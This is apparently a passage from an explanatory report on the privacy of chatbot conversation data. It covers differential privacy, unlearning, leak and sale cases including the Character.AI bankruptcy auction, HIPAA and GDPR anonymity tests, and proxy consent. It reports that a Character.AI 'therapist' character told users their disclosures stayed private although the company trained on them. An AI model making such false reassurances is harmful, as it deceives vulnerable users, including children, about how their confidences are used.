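A company could also fine-tune a model on real chats under differential privacy, use that model to write synthetic chats, and train the chatbot only on those. The privacy guarantee would carry over to the chatbot, because no later use of the synthetic text can weaken it. Reviewers could read the synthetic chats instead of the real ones.

The survey *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early test in which Yue and colleagues used GPT-2 and reviews from Yelp, a site where customers rate businesses, to generate synthetic reviews, then trained classifiers on them. With the largest version of GPT-2, reviews generated under differential privacy were almost as useful as those generated without it. Without differential privacy, the model reproduced planted test sentences 80% of the time.

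Sorting customer reviews is much easier than advising a patient who has stopped treatment. Common complaints about restaurants appear in thousands of reviews, so a model trained with privacy guarantees can learn them without relying on any one customer. A single Fabry patient's chat could have only a small effect on the synthetic dataset, which would probably lack anything new in that patient's experience.

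### Studying logs without training on them

A company can use logs to find where its chatbot fails without training any model on the text. For instance, it could count how often people ask about stopping a treatment and receive only tips on sleep. Clinicians could then write better answers to invented questions, and the company could train on those. OpenAI combined both approaches in its work on users in distress, but it also retrained the model on data from real conversations.

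This removes the risk of extraction, but the company still has to store and process the logs while it studies them. Small counts can also reveal information about individuals, and as in the earlier hospital example, the noise needed to protect them makes the counts almost useless. A company might reliably learn that it often fails people with kidney disease but learn nothing about people with Fabry disease. Patients' organisations could help fill that gap by describing common failures themselves.

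### Removing a person's data after training

If a user asks a company to delete her chats after it has trained a model on them, the most reliable response is to train the model again without them. Doing this for every request is far too expensive for a large model. Unlearning methods instead adjust the existing weights to reduce the influence of particular data.

It is hard to confirm that unlearning has worked, because a model can stop producing a piece of text but still store it. The Enron addresses rarely appeared until Zhang and Mireshghallah trained the models on unrelated facts. Memorised text can also survive further training. Of the passages that Li, Qian and colleagues could extract from a medical model before or after fine-tuning it on new tasks, between 50% and 87% could be extracted both before and after. A convincing test of unlearning would therefore have to include further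 training and attacks by someone who knows the person whose data was meant to be removed, not just a few direct questions.

Strong user-level differential privacy would make such a request easier to meet, because the trained model would already be close to one trained without the user's chats. The company would still have to delete the stored chats.

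## Cases in which conversations from vulnerable users were shared, leaked or sold

Outsiders can get hold of stored conversations without attacking a model. In six cases between 2006 and 2026, organisations published people's private words, gave them to another company, kept them too long, left them unprotected, had to hand them over in a lawsuit, or put them up for sale. Failed anonymisation was clearly the problem only in the first case, AOL's. The others mainly involved weak security, a use people had not expected, or a change of owner, which removing names would have done little to address.

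These cases can show how a promise of privacy fails, but not how often. The public heard about them because a reporter or researcher investigated, a regulator sued, or a court published its files. Nobody counts the organisations that have kept similar records private, or those that shared, leaked or sold them and did not disclose it.

### AOL's search logs

In August 2006 AOL, then a large US internet provider, published about 20 million web searches by some 650,000 customers for academics to study. It had replaced each customer's name with a number, so each person's searches over three months could still be linked. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters worked out that customer 4417749 was Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people called Arnold.

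She had also searched for hand tremors and bipolar disorder. She told the reporters that she often looked up illnesses for her friends, so anyone who read the list as her medical history would have been wrong. AOL apologised, and its chief technology officer resigned. The company also removed the file, but other people had already copied the data. The reporters did this without a language model. In the 2026 experiments on Hacker News users, software did similar work for a few dollars a person.

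### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Crisis Text Line is a US charity whose volunteers exchange text messages with people in distress, many of them teenagers. In 2018 it set up a company, Loris, to sell software that helps customer service staff deal with upset customers. The charity owned part of Loris and hoped its profits would help fund the helpline. It gave Loris crisis conversations after removing names and other identifying details.

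The charity disclosed this in terms of service that ran to about 50 paragraphs. It sent each texter a link to the terms and treated continuing the conversation as consent, but someone who is thinking about suicide is unlikely to read them. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, the charity ended it within days and asked Loris to delete the data. The charity said Loris had not accessed any of the data since early 2020.

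No public report seems to show that anyone identified a texter from Loris's data, so the anonymisation may have worked. People objected to the data's commercial use. The charity had also used its conversations to decide which texters to answer first, having learned, for example, that texters who mentioned ibuprofen were more likely to need an ambulance than those who used the word "suicide". That use drew far less criticism, probably because it helped the next person in crisis. Training a general chatbot falls between these two uses, since the same model may be used to comfort a suicidal teenager and to write advertisements for a paying business.

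### Children's recordings at Amazon

In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission and the US Justice Department accused Amazon of violating US children's privacy rules through Alexa, its voice assistant. They said the company kept children's recordings indefinitely by default, and sometimes kept the written transcripts after parents had deleted the recordings. Amazon denied breaking the law but paid $25 million to settle the case. The settlement also required it to delete children's inactive accounts and barred it from improving its products with recordings that parents had asked it to delete.

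The commission also explained that children speak differently from adults, which made their recordings valuable for teaching Alexa to understand them. This is the argument for including children's data, and it is probably right from an engineering standpoint. But Amazon could have trained on recordings from families who agreed to it and deleted the rest when parents asked. Removing names from the transcripts would not have met those parents' requests for deletion.

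### Children's chats with Bondu toys

Bondu makes soft toys that use AI to talk to children, and it ran a website where parents and staff could read the conversations. In January 2026 WIRED reported that two security researchers, Joseph Thacker and Joel Margolis, had signed in with an ordinary Google account and gained access to more than 50,000 transcripts of families' chats, along with children's names and birth dates and the names of relatives. Bondu took the site down within minutes of hearing from them and reopened it the next day with proper checks. The company found no sign that anyone else had got in.

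This was purely a failure of security. Bondu could not simply have anonymised the records, because the toy used them to remember each child and parents wanted to read what their own child had said. Similarly, an AI company that removes names from its training data usually still holds the original chats so that users can return to them, and a thief would prefer the originals. The company can reduce the risk from theft by keeping those chats for less time, whatever it does with the training copy.

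### ChatGPT logs in a copyright lawsuit

OpenAI told users that it would remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, with some exceptions. In May 2025 a US judge ordered it to keep them. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI's duty to keep deleted chats ended in September, but in November the judge ordered it to give the publishers a sample of 20 million de-identified conversations. A second judge upheld the decision in January 2026.

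OpenAI had argued that more than 99.99% of these chats had nothing to do with the case. The judges thought de-identification and limits on who could read the chats protected users well enough. There seems to be no public report of a leak. But if one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, as Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, the sample would include about 67,000 such conversations.

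OpenAI resisted this disclosure, unlike the organisations that chose to use people's words for a new purpose. The case shows that a company cannot guarantee its deletion policy, because a court can override it. The only chats a court cannot obtain are those the company has already deleted or never stored.

### What Character.AI users wrote and what they were told

Character.AI, an app from Character Technologies, lets people talk to invented characters, many of them created by other users. Some characters posed as therapists or physicians. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) describes users discussing self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and characters drawing children into explicit sexual talk.

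When two US consumer groups tested a therapist character on Character.AI, it promised that "anything you share here stays just between you and me". *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) contrasts this with the company's training disclosure, in which the company states that it trains models on users' interactions and that the data may contain personal information. The promise came from a model rather than the company, but a lonely 13-year-old cannot be expected to know the difference, and is much more likely to read a character's message than a page of documentation.

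In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and its founders. The complaint, *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), accuses the company of lacking effective checks to keep out children under 13. According to Jones, Kentucky also alleges that the company did not get verifiable consent from those children's parents, used minors' personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* reports that the state wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

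Some of these allegations are more plausible than others. The company admits that it trains on users' conversations, and it allowed teenagers to use the app for years, so it very likely trained on some of their chats. It is harder to judge whether the company concealed this, because it published a training disclosure. The number of users under 13 is also unclear, because a child who lies about her age appears as an adult in the company's records.

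In November 2025, the company stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling the changes "extraordinary steps". Kentucky alleges in a complaint filed six weeks later that children could still get in by entering a false birth date. The dispute became more important when the company tried to sell its users' accounts.

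### The bankruptcy and the first contract

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. The company announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it would sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. Disney offered $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. Duncan (2026) notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the states objected to that deal too. The users' conversations were in the other part of the sale, along with the app and the brand.

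That part covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to people registered as minors. The company had linked each chat to the user's profile and internet address, and had given risk scores to users it flagged. The scores were presumably meant to keep people safe, but they would also give a buyer a list of the users the company found most worrying.

In October, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract that the company filed in early November. The company could still have added protections when it signed with a particular buyer, or the judge could have included them in the order approving the sale.

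Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the first bid for Character.ai, offering $10 million. Its owners had registered it in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character Technologies chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, describes the contract the two companies signed on 16 November. Character Technologies made promises to the buyer about users' consent, age checks and minors, but these expired when the sale closed. The buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety for the period afterwards. The deal also depended on a court order that let the data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties".

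At first, users could not find out who would hold their chats. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret because disclosure could reveal the backer's investment strategy. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company later named the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, and that the judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder.

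### The states' objection and the privacy policy

In late November the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General, they argued that the proposed terms would free the buyer from the company's existing privacy promises, let it ignore users who wanted their data deleted, and let it pass the chats to another owner without telling users or the court. They complained that the company had told bidders about safety failures that it had not disclosed to the judge. They asked the court to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale, and to attach conditions protecting everyone else.

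Much of the dispute was about what users had been promised. The states cited the privacy policy's statement that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The company argued that the same policy already allowed the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of other news reports. A single policy can support both positions, because companies often promise not to sell personal data and, further down, reserve the right to pass it on if the business changes hands. Few readers of the promise would guess that it does not cover a sale of the whole company.

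The dispute over wording matters under US bankruptcy law. If a bankrupt company's policy forbids passing on personal data, the company can normally do so only after an independent privacy ombudsman is appointed and the court approves the sale. It can avoid that step if it persuades the court that its policy allows the transfer.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. Three days later the judge, Brendan Shannon, declined to require one but encouraged the company to consider it. On 18 November the Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson as ombudsman. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), a statement from Oregon's justice department, credits the state's attorney general with securing the review. An ombudsman can advise the court but cannot block a sale, and Thomson had less than three weeks before the hearing to consider the conversations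 of millions of people.

EPIC's *AI Weekly* quotes Calli Schroeder, a lawyer at the campaign group, who compared bankruptcy to a chance to "get out of all your privacy obligations free of charge", which goes too far as a general rule. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, the buyer agreed to keep 23andMe's existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data. But those protections depended on the buyer's agreement, and Smirks and Pangs had accepted nothing similar in its November contract.

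### The auction and the company's reply

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. The company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published the next day, puts the bid at "over $32 million in cash and other valuable consideration". The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The total is roughly $1.50 per US account, though it also pays for the brand, the apps and the AI models.

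On 5 December, the sale still needed the court's approval, which the judge was due to consider on 7 and 8 December. The company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month. If the sale fell through, another bidder, Immersive Holdings, could buy the platform.

In its announcement, the company denied that this was "a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs would run the platform, and users' information would move with it so they could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The company also promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18, or any data associated with them, to the buyer.

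The first point has some merit. People form attachments to these characters, and someone who has talked to one every night for two years might be more distressed if it suddenly disappeared than if its owner changed. The buyer also has a commercial reason to treat users well if it wants them to stay. To keep them, it needs chats that are still linked to their accounts, so it can't anonymise them.

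But the buyer's reason for wanting the chats does not limit what it may do with them later. It could fail after running the app for six months and sell the chats again. The company described the buyer as committed to high privacy standards, but users could rely on those standards more if they were in the contract or the court's order. An order could let the new owner use old chats only to run the service, and require it to ask users before training on the chats or passing them on. It could also require the owner to delete the histories of people who never log in again, since they gain nothing from the transfer.

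The promise about minors addresses the states' most serious complaint, and their objection may well have helped bring it about. It probably won't cover every child, though, because the company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to minors. If a hypothetical one in ten of the minors with accounts had registered as an adult and escaped the company's age checks, the 2.1 million known accounts would be nine-tenths of the total, and the other 230,000 or so would go to the buyer as adults' accounts.

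Other users were children when they wrote their chats but are adults now. The app launched in September 2022, so someone who joined at 15 could be 19 by the time of the sale. The states' filing asked for protection for chats that people wrote as minors, but the company's promise covered "accounts of under-18 users". Read literally, the promise would let the buyer have what a 19-year-old wrote at 15. The company could prevent this by using birth dates to find and remove messages that users wrote before turning 18, if the birth dates were accurate.

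Adults get no such exclusion, although the states wanted sensitive chats left out regardless of the user's age. If a 40-year-old woman told a "therapist" character that she wanted to die, her chats would be transferred with everyone else's. As with training, companies find it much easier to exclude users by age than by illness or distress. Here they could at least start by excluding chats by type of character, because a conversation with a supposed therapist or physician is likely to be sensitive whoever the user is.

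### Models trained on the chats

Smirks and Pangs would also get Character.AI's models. Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the data and the models until it knows how the company built them. If the company had no right to use children's conversations, deleting them would still leave it with a model they had improved and the money from selling that model. The states also asked the court to exclude certain sensitive data, and the models trained on it, from the sale. They cited cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies to destroy such models.

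The extraction experiments suggest that the privacy risk is small for most chats, but larger for someone who told the same story to the same character for months. Nobody outside Character.AI seems to have tested its models this way. Jones gives the example of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide and whose mother sued the company in 2024. The parties settled in October 2026, and the public still doesn't know whether the company trained on his chats.

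The other reason applies even if a model never reveals any of its training data. A company that can sell a model after training it on data unlawfully has less reason to ask permission, because at worst it must delete data it no longer needs. This seems to be the stronger argument, particularly for a bankrupt company, which may have little money left to pay a fine.

Removing only the children's contribution from the models would normally mean training them again. If the models were instead withheld from the sale, the buyer would have to replace them to keep the characters running, and would presumably pay less. The company's creditors would then lose money, and perhaps so would families who are suing it. Jones accepts that the court has good reason to sell before the assets lose value.

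A pause would be less damaging than destroying the models, and the court may have records to examine. Jones reports that, according to the states' filings, Character Technologies told its buyer it had kept records showing, in material respects, where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied. The ombudsman or another expert could check whether minors' chats went into particular models. If the records show that one model was trained only on adults' chats or licensed text, the buyer could have that model while the court considered the rest.

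The company did not address this argument in its December announcement. Its promise covers under-18s' accounts and "their associated data", but it lists the AI models among the assets that Smirks and Pangs will receive. On those terms, the buyer would not receive a 16-year-old's conversations but would still receive any model that the company had trained on them.

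## What the law accepts as anonymous, and who may consent for another person

Privacy laws generally stop applying once data is anonymous. If a company's redacted chats pass the legal test, it can train on them without asking a child, a parent or anyone else. How hard the test is to pass depends on the country. The main US health rule relies largely on a list of details to remove, while under EU law data is anonymous only if no one could realistically identify the person.

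### The US health privacy rule

HIPAA, the main US law on medical records, gives organisations two ways to de-identify a record. The first, Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers and household. According to the US health department, HHS, these include names, most places smaller than a state, dates more exact than a year, phone numbers, internet addresses, full-face photographs, and any other unique number, characteristic or code. Ages up to 89, diagnoses and family circumstances can stay in.

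The organisation must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining details could identify the patient. HHS says an organisation would have such knowledge if, for example, it knew that the record described the patient as a former president of the state university. But knowing about re-identification studies is not in itself actual knowledge, and HHS does not expect organisations to assume that every recipient has the researchers' skills. A hospital could therefore know that language models have named people from their interviews and still rely on Safe Harbor.

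Under the second method, a qualified expert determines that the risk that an expected recipient could identify the patient from the record and other reasonably available information is "very small". The rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small". This method suits conversations better than a fixed list because the expert can consider what the text reveals and who will read it. But no expert could read each of a million chats, so a company would have to assess them in bulk.

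Once a record passes either test, HIPAA no longer restricts what anyone does with it, although HHS accepts that some risk of identification remains.

Most consumer chatbots fall outside HIPAA, which covers health insurers, clearinghouses that process health data for billing, healthcare providers that handle certain transactions electronically, and companies that process patient data for any of them. An AI company that supplies a chatbot to a hospital may therefore have to follow HIPAA. But when the bus driver with Fabry disease asks ChatGPT about his infusions, OpenAI is not acting for his clinic, so HIPAA does not protect his message. A chatbot company outside HIPAA can still use the Safe Harbor list, but it is free to choose a shorter one.

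### The EU test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a company must consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time required and the available technology. Data can therefore stop being anonymous as technology improves. For example, a search that once took a skilled investigator several days may become a likely way to identify an ordinary person when it costs only a few dollars.

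The same data can also be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in September 2025, in a case about the failed Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* explains, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could match to the names. It then sent comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the writers it would. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy at EU institutions, objected.

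The court held that whether coded data is personal depends on the circumstances, such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people concerned, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. But this did not excuse the SRB. According to Clifford Chance's *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025), the court also found that the comments related to their authors because they expressed personal opinions, and that whether an organisation must tell people about the recipients of their data depends on what it knows when it collects the data. Although the case concerned an EU agency, Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR defines personal data in the same way, so the ruling matters for companies too.

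An AI company in the SRB's position would have to tell users about an outside contractor even if the contractor could not identify anyone. A contractor that receives chats is less able to rely on the ruling, because a chat often contains enough detail to identify its writer without the code.

### When a model is itself anonymous

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, applied the GDPR's test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. The board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, rejecting the argument developers had sometimes made that a model contains only numbers and therefore no personal data. Such a model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data directly from the model or obtain it, intentionally or not,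 through ordinary prompts.

Regulators decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. Under the opinion, they should examine how the developer chose and cleaned the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, how well the model resisted attacks, and what records the developer kept. A developer that cannot document its tests may fail this assessment even if its model never leaks anything.

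Under this standard, the medical model that reproduced patients' notes when given their appointment details would almost certainly count as personal data. VaultGemma, which Google trained with differential privacy, would have a much stronger claim to being anonymous. The opinion does not set a numerical limit or specify which attacks to test. A company could therefore test its model only with prompts a stranger might write, although a relative who knows the person's name and appointments could extract far more.

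### The proposal to change the EU definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would no longer be personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if another organisation could. An AI developer that bought redacted chats from an app company might then have treated them as outside the GDPR.

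The national governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, removed the new definition of personal data from a draft dated 20 February 2026, according to IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus* (Tar, 2026) reported that in August Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the definition when an organisation cannot identify the person, while Portugal wanted no change.

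On 21 October the Council agreed a position that keeps the existing definition and adds standards for pseudonymisation. White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that final negotiations could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. In mid-November the *Digitaler Omnibus* coverage on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned. The existing definition therefore still applies in December 2026.

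### The tests applied to one teenager's chat

Suppose the 14-year-old girl from the earlier examples has narcolepsy, which affects roughly one person in 2,000, and a company has redacted her message:

> I'm 14 and I have narcolepsy. I fell asleep on stage in the school play and half of SCHOOL filmed it. Mum and Dad split up in DATE and they don't know I've stopped my tablets. Is that dangerous?

HIPAA would not apply to this message, but the company might choose to follow HIPAA's standards. The table shows the likely result under each test.

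| Test | Is the chat anonymous? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Probably | The list does not clearly cover her age, illness or accident on stage |
| Expert assessment | Depends on who will read it | Her classmates could identify her, but most strangers could not |
| GDPR, for the AI company | No | The company can match the text to the original chat and her account |
| GDPR, for an outside contractor | Possibly | The contractor has no account data and probably does not know her |
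| EDPB opinion, for a model trained on the chat | Possibly | A model is unlikely to repeat a short chat it saw once, but the company must show this |

Everyone who watched the play knows who fell asleep. If the company knew that a video of her falling asleep had spread online, it would arguably have actual knowledge that the detail could identify her, and would have to remove the detail to meet Safe Harbor. Otherwise the detail could probably stay.

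The GDPR's test is stricter because it includes identification by other people, so a company cannot judge whether a chat is anonymous from the words alone. If the company published the redacted chat in a research dataset, a classmate could easily recognise the girl, and the text would be hard to call anonymous. If only a few reviewers in another country ever saw it, the company might reasonably argue that the text was anonymous once it had deleted the original and anything else that linked the text to her.

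### Parental consent for children under 13

US federal law requires parental consent for online data collection only for children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission amended its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. The rule applies to services aimed at children and to others that actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. It clearly covers a talking toy, but it covers a general chatbot used by an 11-year-old with a false birth date only if the company finds out her age. It also covers only information collected from a child, so it does not protect the disabled boy whose mother asks a chatbot about his seizures.

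A company covered by the rule must normally notify a parent and get verifiable consent before collecting anything. It can check that the person is a parent by, for instance, using a payment card, asking questions a 12-year-old could not answer, or comparing the parent's face with an identity document. These checks put many people off. One industry programme told the FTC that at most 11% of parents use the card method even when they know the company will refund the charge. The amended rule lets companies check the card without charging it.

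The amended rule also requires separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the service needs the disclosure to work. The FTC says that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" do not fall under that exception. If a toy company sends a boy's words to an AI developer because the toy cannot answer him otherwise, the parent's original consent is enough. If the developer also wants to train its own models on those words, the toy company must ask the parent separately, and a parent who refuses can still let the boy use the toy.

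The toy company does not need separate consent to train its own model, because it has not disclosed anything to a third party. If a company collects children's information to improve its service, the FTC requires its online notice to state this purpose, the business need for keeping the information, and a deletion date. The rule's discussion of internal uses does not specifically mention AI training. A parent may therefore have to accept the training to use the toy.

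A different provision forbids companies from making a child give more information than an activity reasonably requires. A parent could try to use it against internal training, but the company could reply that it is only reusing words the boy had to say to the toy. The result seems strange because the boy's words end up in a model either way, yet a large company that builds both the toy and the model can train with one consent, while a small toy maker that relies on another company's model needs two.

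Redaction might take a chat outside the rule. Facts about a child, such as an illness, count as personal information only when a company combines them with an identifier the rule lists, such as a name or an account identifier. State attorneys general asked the FTC to include facts that someone could reasonably link to a child's personal information, but it declined, saying the wording was already broad. If the girl with narcolepsy were 12, the company would need a parent's consent to collect her original chat. It could then argue that the rule no longer covered the redacted copy, even though her whole school could recognise her from it.

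The rule also requires companies to delete children's personal information once they no longer reasonably need it for the specific purposes for which they collected it, and bars them from keeping it indefinitely (eCFR, *Data retention and deletion requirements*). It sets no maximum number of years, so a company that lists product improvement among its purposes has some freedom to choose how long to keep the information. The rule also leaves open whether a model that has memorised a child's words still "retains" them.

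### Teenagers and health data

Above the age of 12, protection in the US depends largely on state law. California requires a 13- to 15-year-old's own agreement before a business sells their data or shares it for targeted advertising, but this rule does not cover a company training its own model. New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, covers users under 18 when a service is aimed at minors or its operator knows that the user is one. The operator needs a teenager's informed consent for any use of their data that is not strictly necessary for a permitted purpose. Permitted purposes include internal business operations, but not research and development, so the act appears to rule out training on teenagers' chats by default.

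The GDPR lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, but countries can lower this to as young as 13. Sweden chose 13 and France 15, while Germany kept 16. The 14-year-old could therefore agree to AI training on her data if she lived in Stockholm, but would need a parent's permission in Berlin.

These ages matter only if the company relies on consent. It can instead claim a "legitimate interest" in using the data, which it must weigh against the interests of the people concerned, with particular care for children. People can then object to the use of their data. The EDPB accepted in Opinion 28/2024 that a legitimate interest could justify developing an AI model in some cases.

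The Council's October position would make this easier. noyb's *AI* (2026), from a privacy campaign group, reports that the new Article 88bis would generally presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, without asking for consent. The group calls this "digital expropriation". Its account may understate the remaining protection, since it acknowledges that the text refers to the existing right to object. But that right is of limited use to a child who doesn't know about the training, or to an adult with dementia who cannot find the form. If the proposal became law, companies would also have less reason to anonymise chats, because they could more easily justify using personal ones.

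EU law protects health data more strongly. To use it, a company generally needs explicit consent or another specific exception, and a legitimate interest alone is not enough. The girl's message is clearly about her health, so a company that trained on it only because she had not opted out would have a weak legal case. White reports that the Council wants to allow sensitive data to be used in AI training with new safeguards, but this is not yet law either.

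Some US states partly fill the gap that HIPAA leaves. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires consent for uses of consumer health data beyond what is necessary to provide the product a person asked for. A company does not need to train its next model to answer a question about narcolepsy, so it would probably need consent to train on that question. But the act does not cover de-identified data, so the company could again try to rely on redaction.

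### Adults who need help to decide

Parents normally can no longer consent for their children once the children become adults, but some adults cannot easily understand what training an AI on their chats means. The GDPR has no general rule on who may consent for these adults, so this depends on national law.

Under guardianship, a court appoints someone to make decisions for an adult it considers unable to make them. Some guardians can decide almost everything, while others can decide only particular matters, such as money or medical treatment. Suppose a 30-year-old man with a learning disability talks to a chatbot. If his sister is his guardian with broad powers, she can probably allow training on his chats without asking him. If she controls only his finances, it is doubtful that she can make this decision.

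Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, instead recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires countries to give them access to the support they need to use it. Under supported decision-making, which is based on this article, the sister would explain to her brother that strangers might read his messages and that the company would use them to build its product. She might show him the setting and go through an old conversation with him. He would then decide, and he could change his mind later.

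The UN committee that monitors the convention went further in its General Comment No. 1 (2014), calling on countries to abolish guardianship and other systems in which one person decides for another. If real efforts fail to establish what a person wants, the committee says the decision should follow the best interpretation of their will and preferences, not someone else's view of their best interests. For a woman with advanced dementia who had always guarded her privacy, this would mean refusing to let her chats be used for training, even if her daughter sincerely believed that it would help other people with dementia.

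Many governments have not gone this far. When Australia ratified the convention, it declared that it understood Article 12 to allow others to decide for a person as a last resort, with safeguards. The US has signed the convention but not ratified it. In 2023, Ireland replaced its old system of wardship with several levels of help. The lowest is an assistant who explains information, and the highest is a representative appointed by a court.

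There are reasonable arguments for keeping some form of guardianship. Some people with severe brain injuries cannot express a preference about anything as abstract as AI training. A relative who is meant to support someone can also pressure them and, unlike a guardian, may not have to answer to a court.

But these arguments are weaker for training than for surgery. A patient may die if nobody can decide about an operation, whereas a company can leave the training setting off and the man can use the chatbot just as before. A company that trains by default treats his silence as permission. Leaving the setting off disadvantages disabled people as a group if models then learn less about how they communicate. Even so, a company could recruit people who can decide with support before relying on proxies for those who can't.

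### Withdrawing consent and deleting chats

Under the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and companies must make withdrawing as easy as consenting. Withdrawal stops future use that relied on the consent but does not make earlier training unlawful. People can also ask a company to delete their data in many situations. This right applies in particular to data that online services collected from children, who can still use it after they grow up. A 19-year-old in the EU could ask Character.AI to delete what she wrote to one of its characters at 15.

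De-identification can make this right harder to use. If a company can show that it cannot tell whose chat it holds, it generally does not have to act on a deletion request unless the person supplies information that lets it find the chat. The girl with narcolepsy could quote her message, but only if she remembered the wording and knew that the company had kept a redacted copy. Her classmates might recognise the chat at once while she had no practical way to get it deleted.

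In the US, the FTC's rule lets parents of children under 13 review the kinds of information a company has collected, have that information deleted and stop its further use. These rights are clearest for stored data, such as the transcripts at issue in the Alexa case. Removing the influence of a child's data from a trained model is much harder, and regulators have sometimes ordered companies to destroy the model.

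### Orders to destroy models

In March 2022 the US government settled a case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The Federal Trade Commission had accused them of collecting children's data without proper notice or parental consent. Children could sign up by claiming to be over 13. Hundreds later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, but kept their access.

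The companies paid a $1.5 million penalty and had to delete the data they had collected unlawfully, along with any models or algorithms they had developed wholly or partly from it. Because they agreed to the order, no court decided whether the commission could have imposed it against their will. There seems to be no public account of which models, if any, they destroyed.

A rule this strict is easier to apply to a weight-loss app than to a general chatbot. Taken literally, it would force a company to withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people because of one child's unlawfully collected chat. A regulator would probably hesitate to go that far. It could instead order the company to leave the chats out of its next model and retire the current one by a fixed date. This would remove most of the company's benefit from the chats without cutting off every user at once.

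According to the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024, EU regulators can also order a company to erase unlawfully used data or, if that is not possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. But if the developer shows that the finished model is anonymous, the board thinks unlawful training should not affect the model's later use. A company could therefore train on children's chats without a valid legal basis, use strong enough privacy protection that nobody could extract the chats, and keep the model, though it could still be fined for the training. In the Kurbo settlement, by contrast, the companies had to destroy the models whether or not anyone could extract a child's data from them.

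## Studies of consent given by parents, carers and vulnerable people themselves

When a child or a disabled adult cannot legally consent, a parent, guardian or carer may consent for them, which researchers call proxy consent. This consent should protect the person and, for an adult, follow what they would have wanted. But many parents know little about what their children tell chatbots or what companies do with the chats, and relatives often wrongly predict an adult's medical choices.

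### What parents know and what they would allow

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*, surveyed 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in autumn 2025. They found that 64% of the teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of the parents thought their teenager did, and about three in ten weren't sure. Only 18% of parents were comfortable with a teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. The Pew Research Center's main report on the survey (2026) found that 12% of teenagers had done so. Most of those teenagers probably had a parent who disapproved or was unsure.

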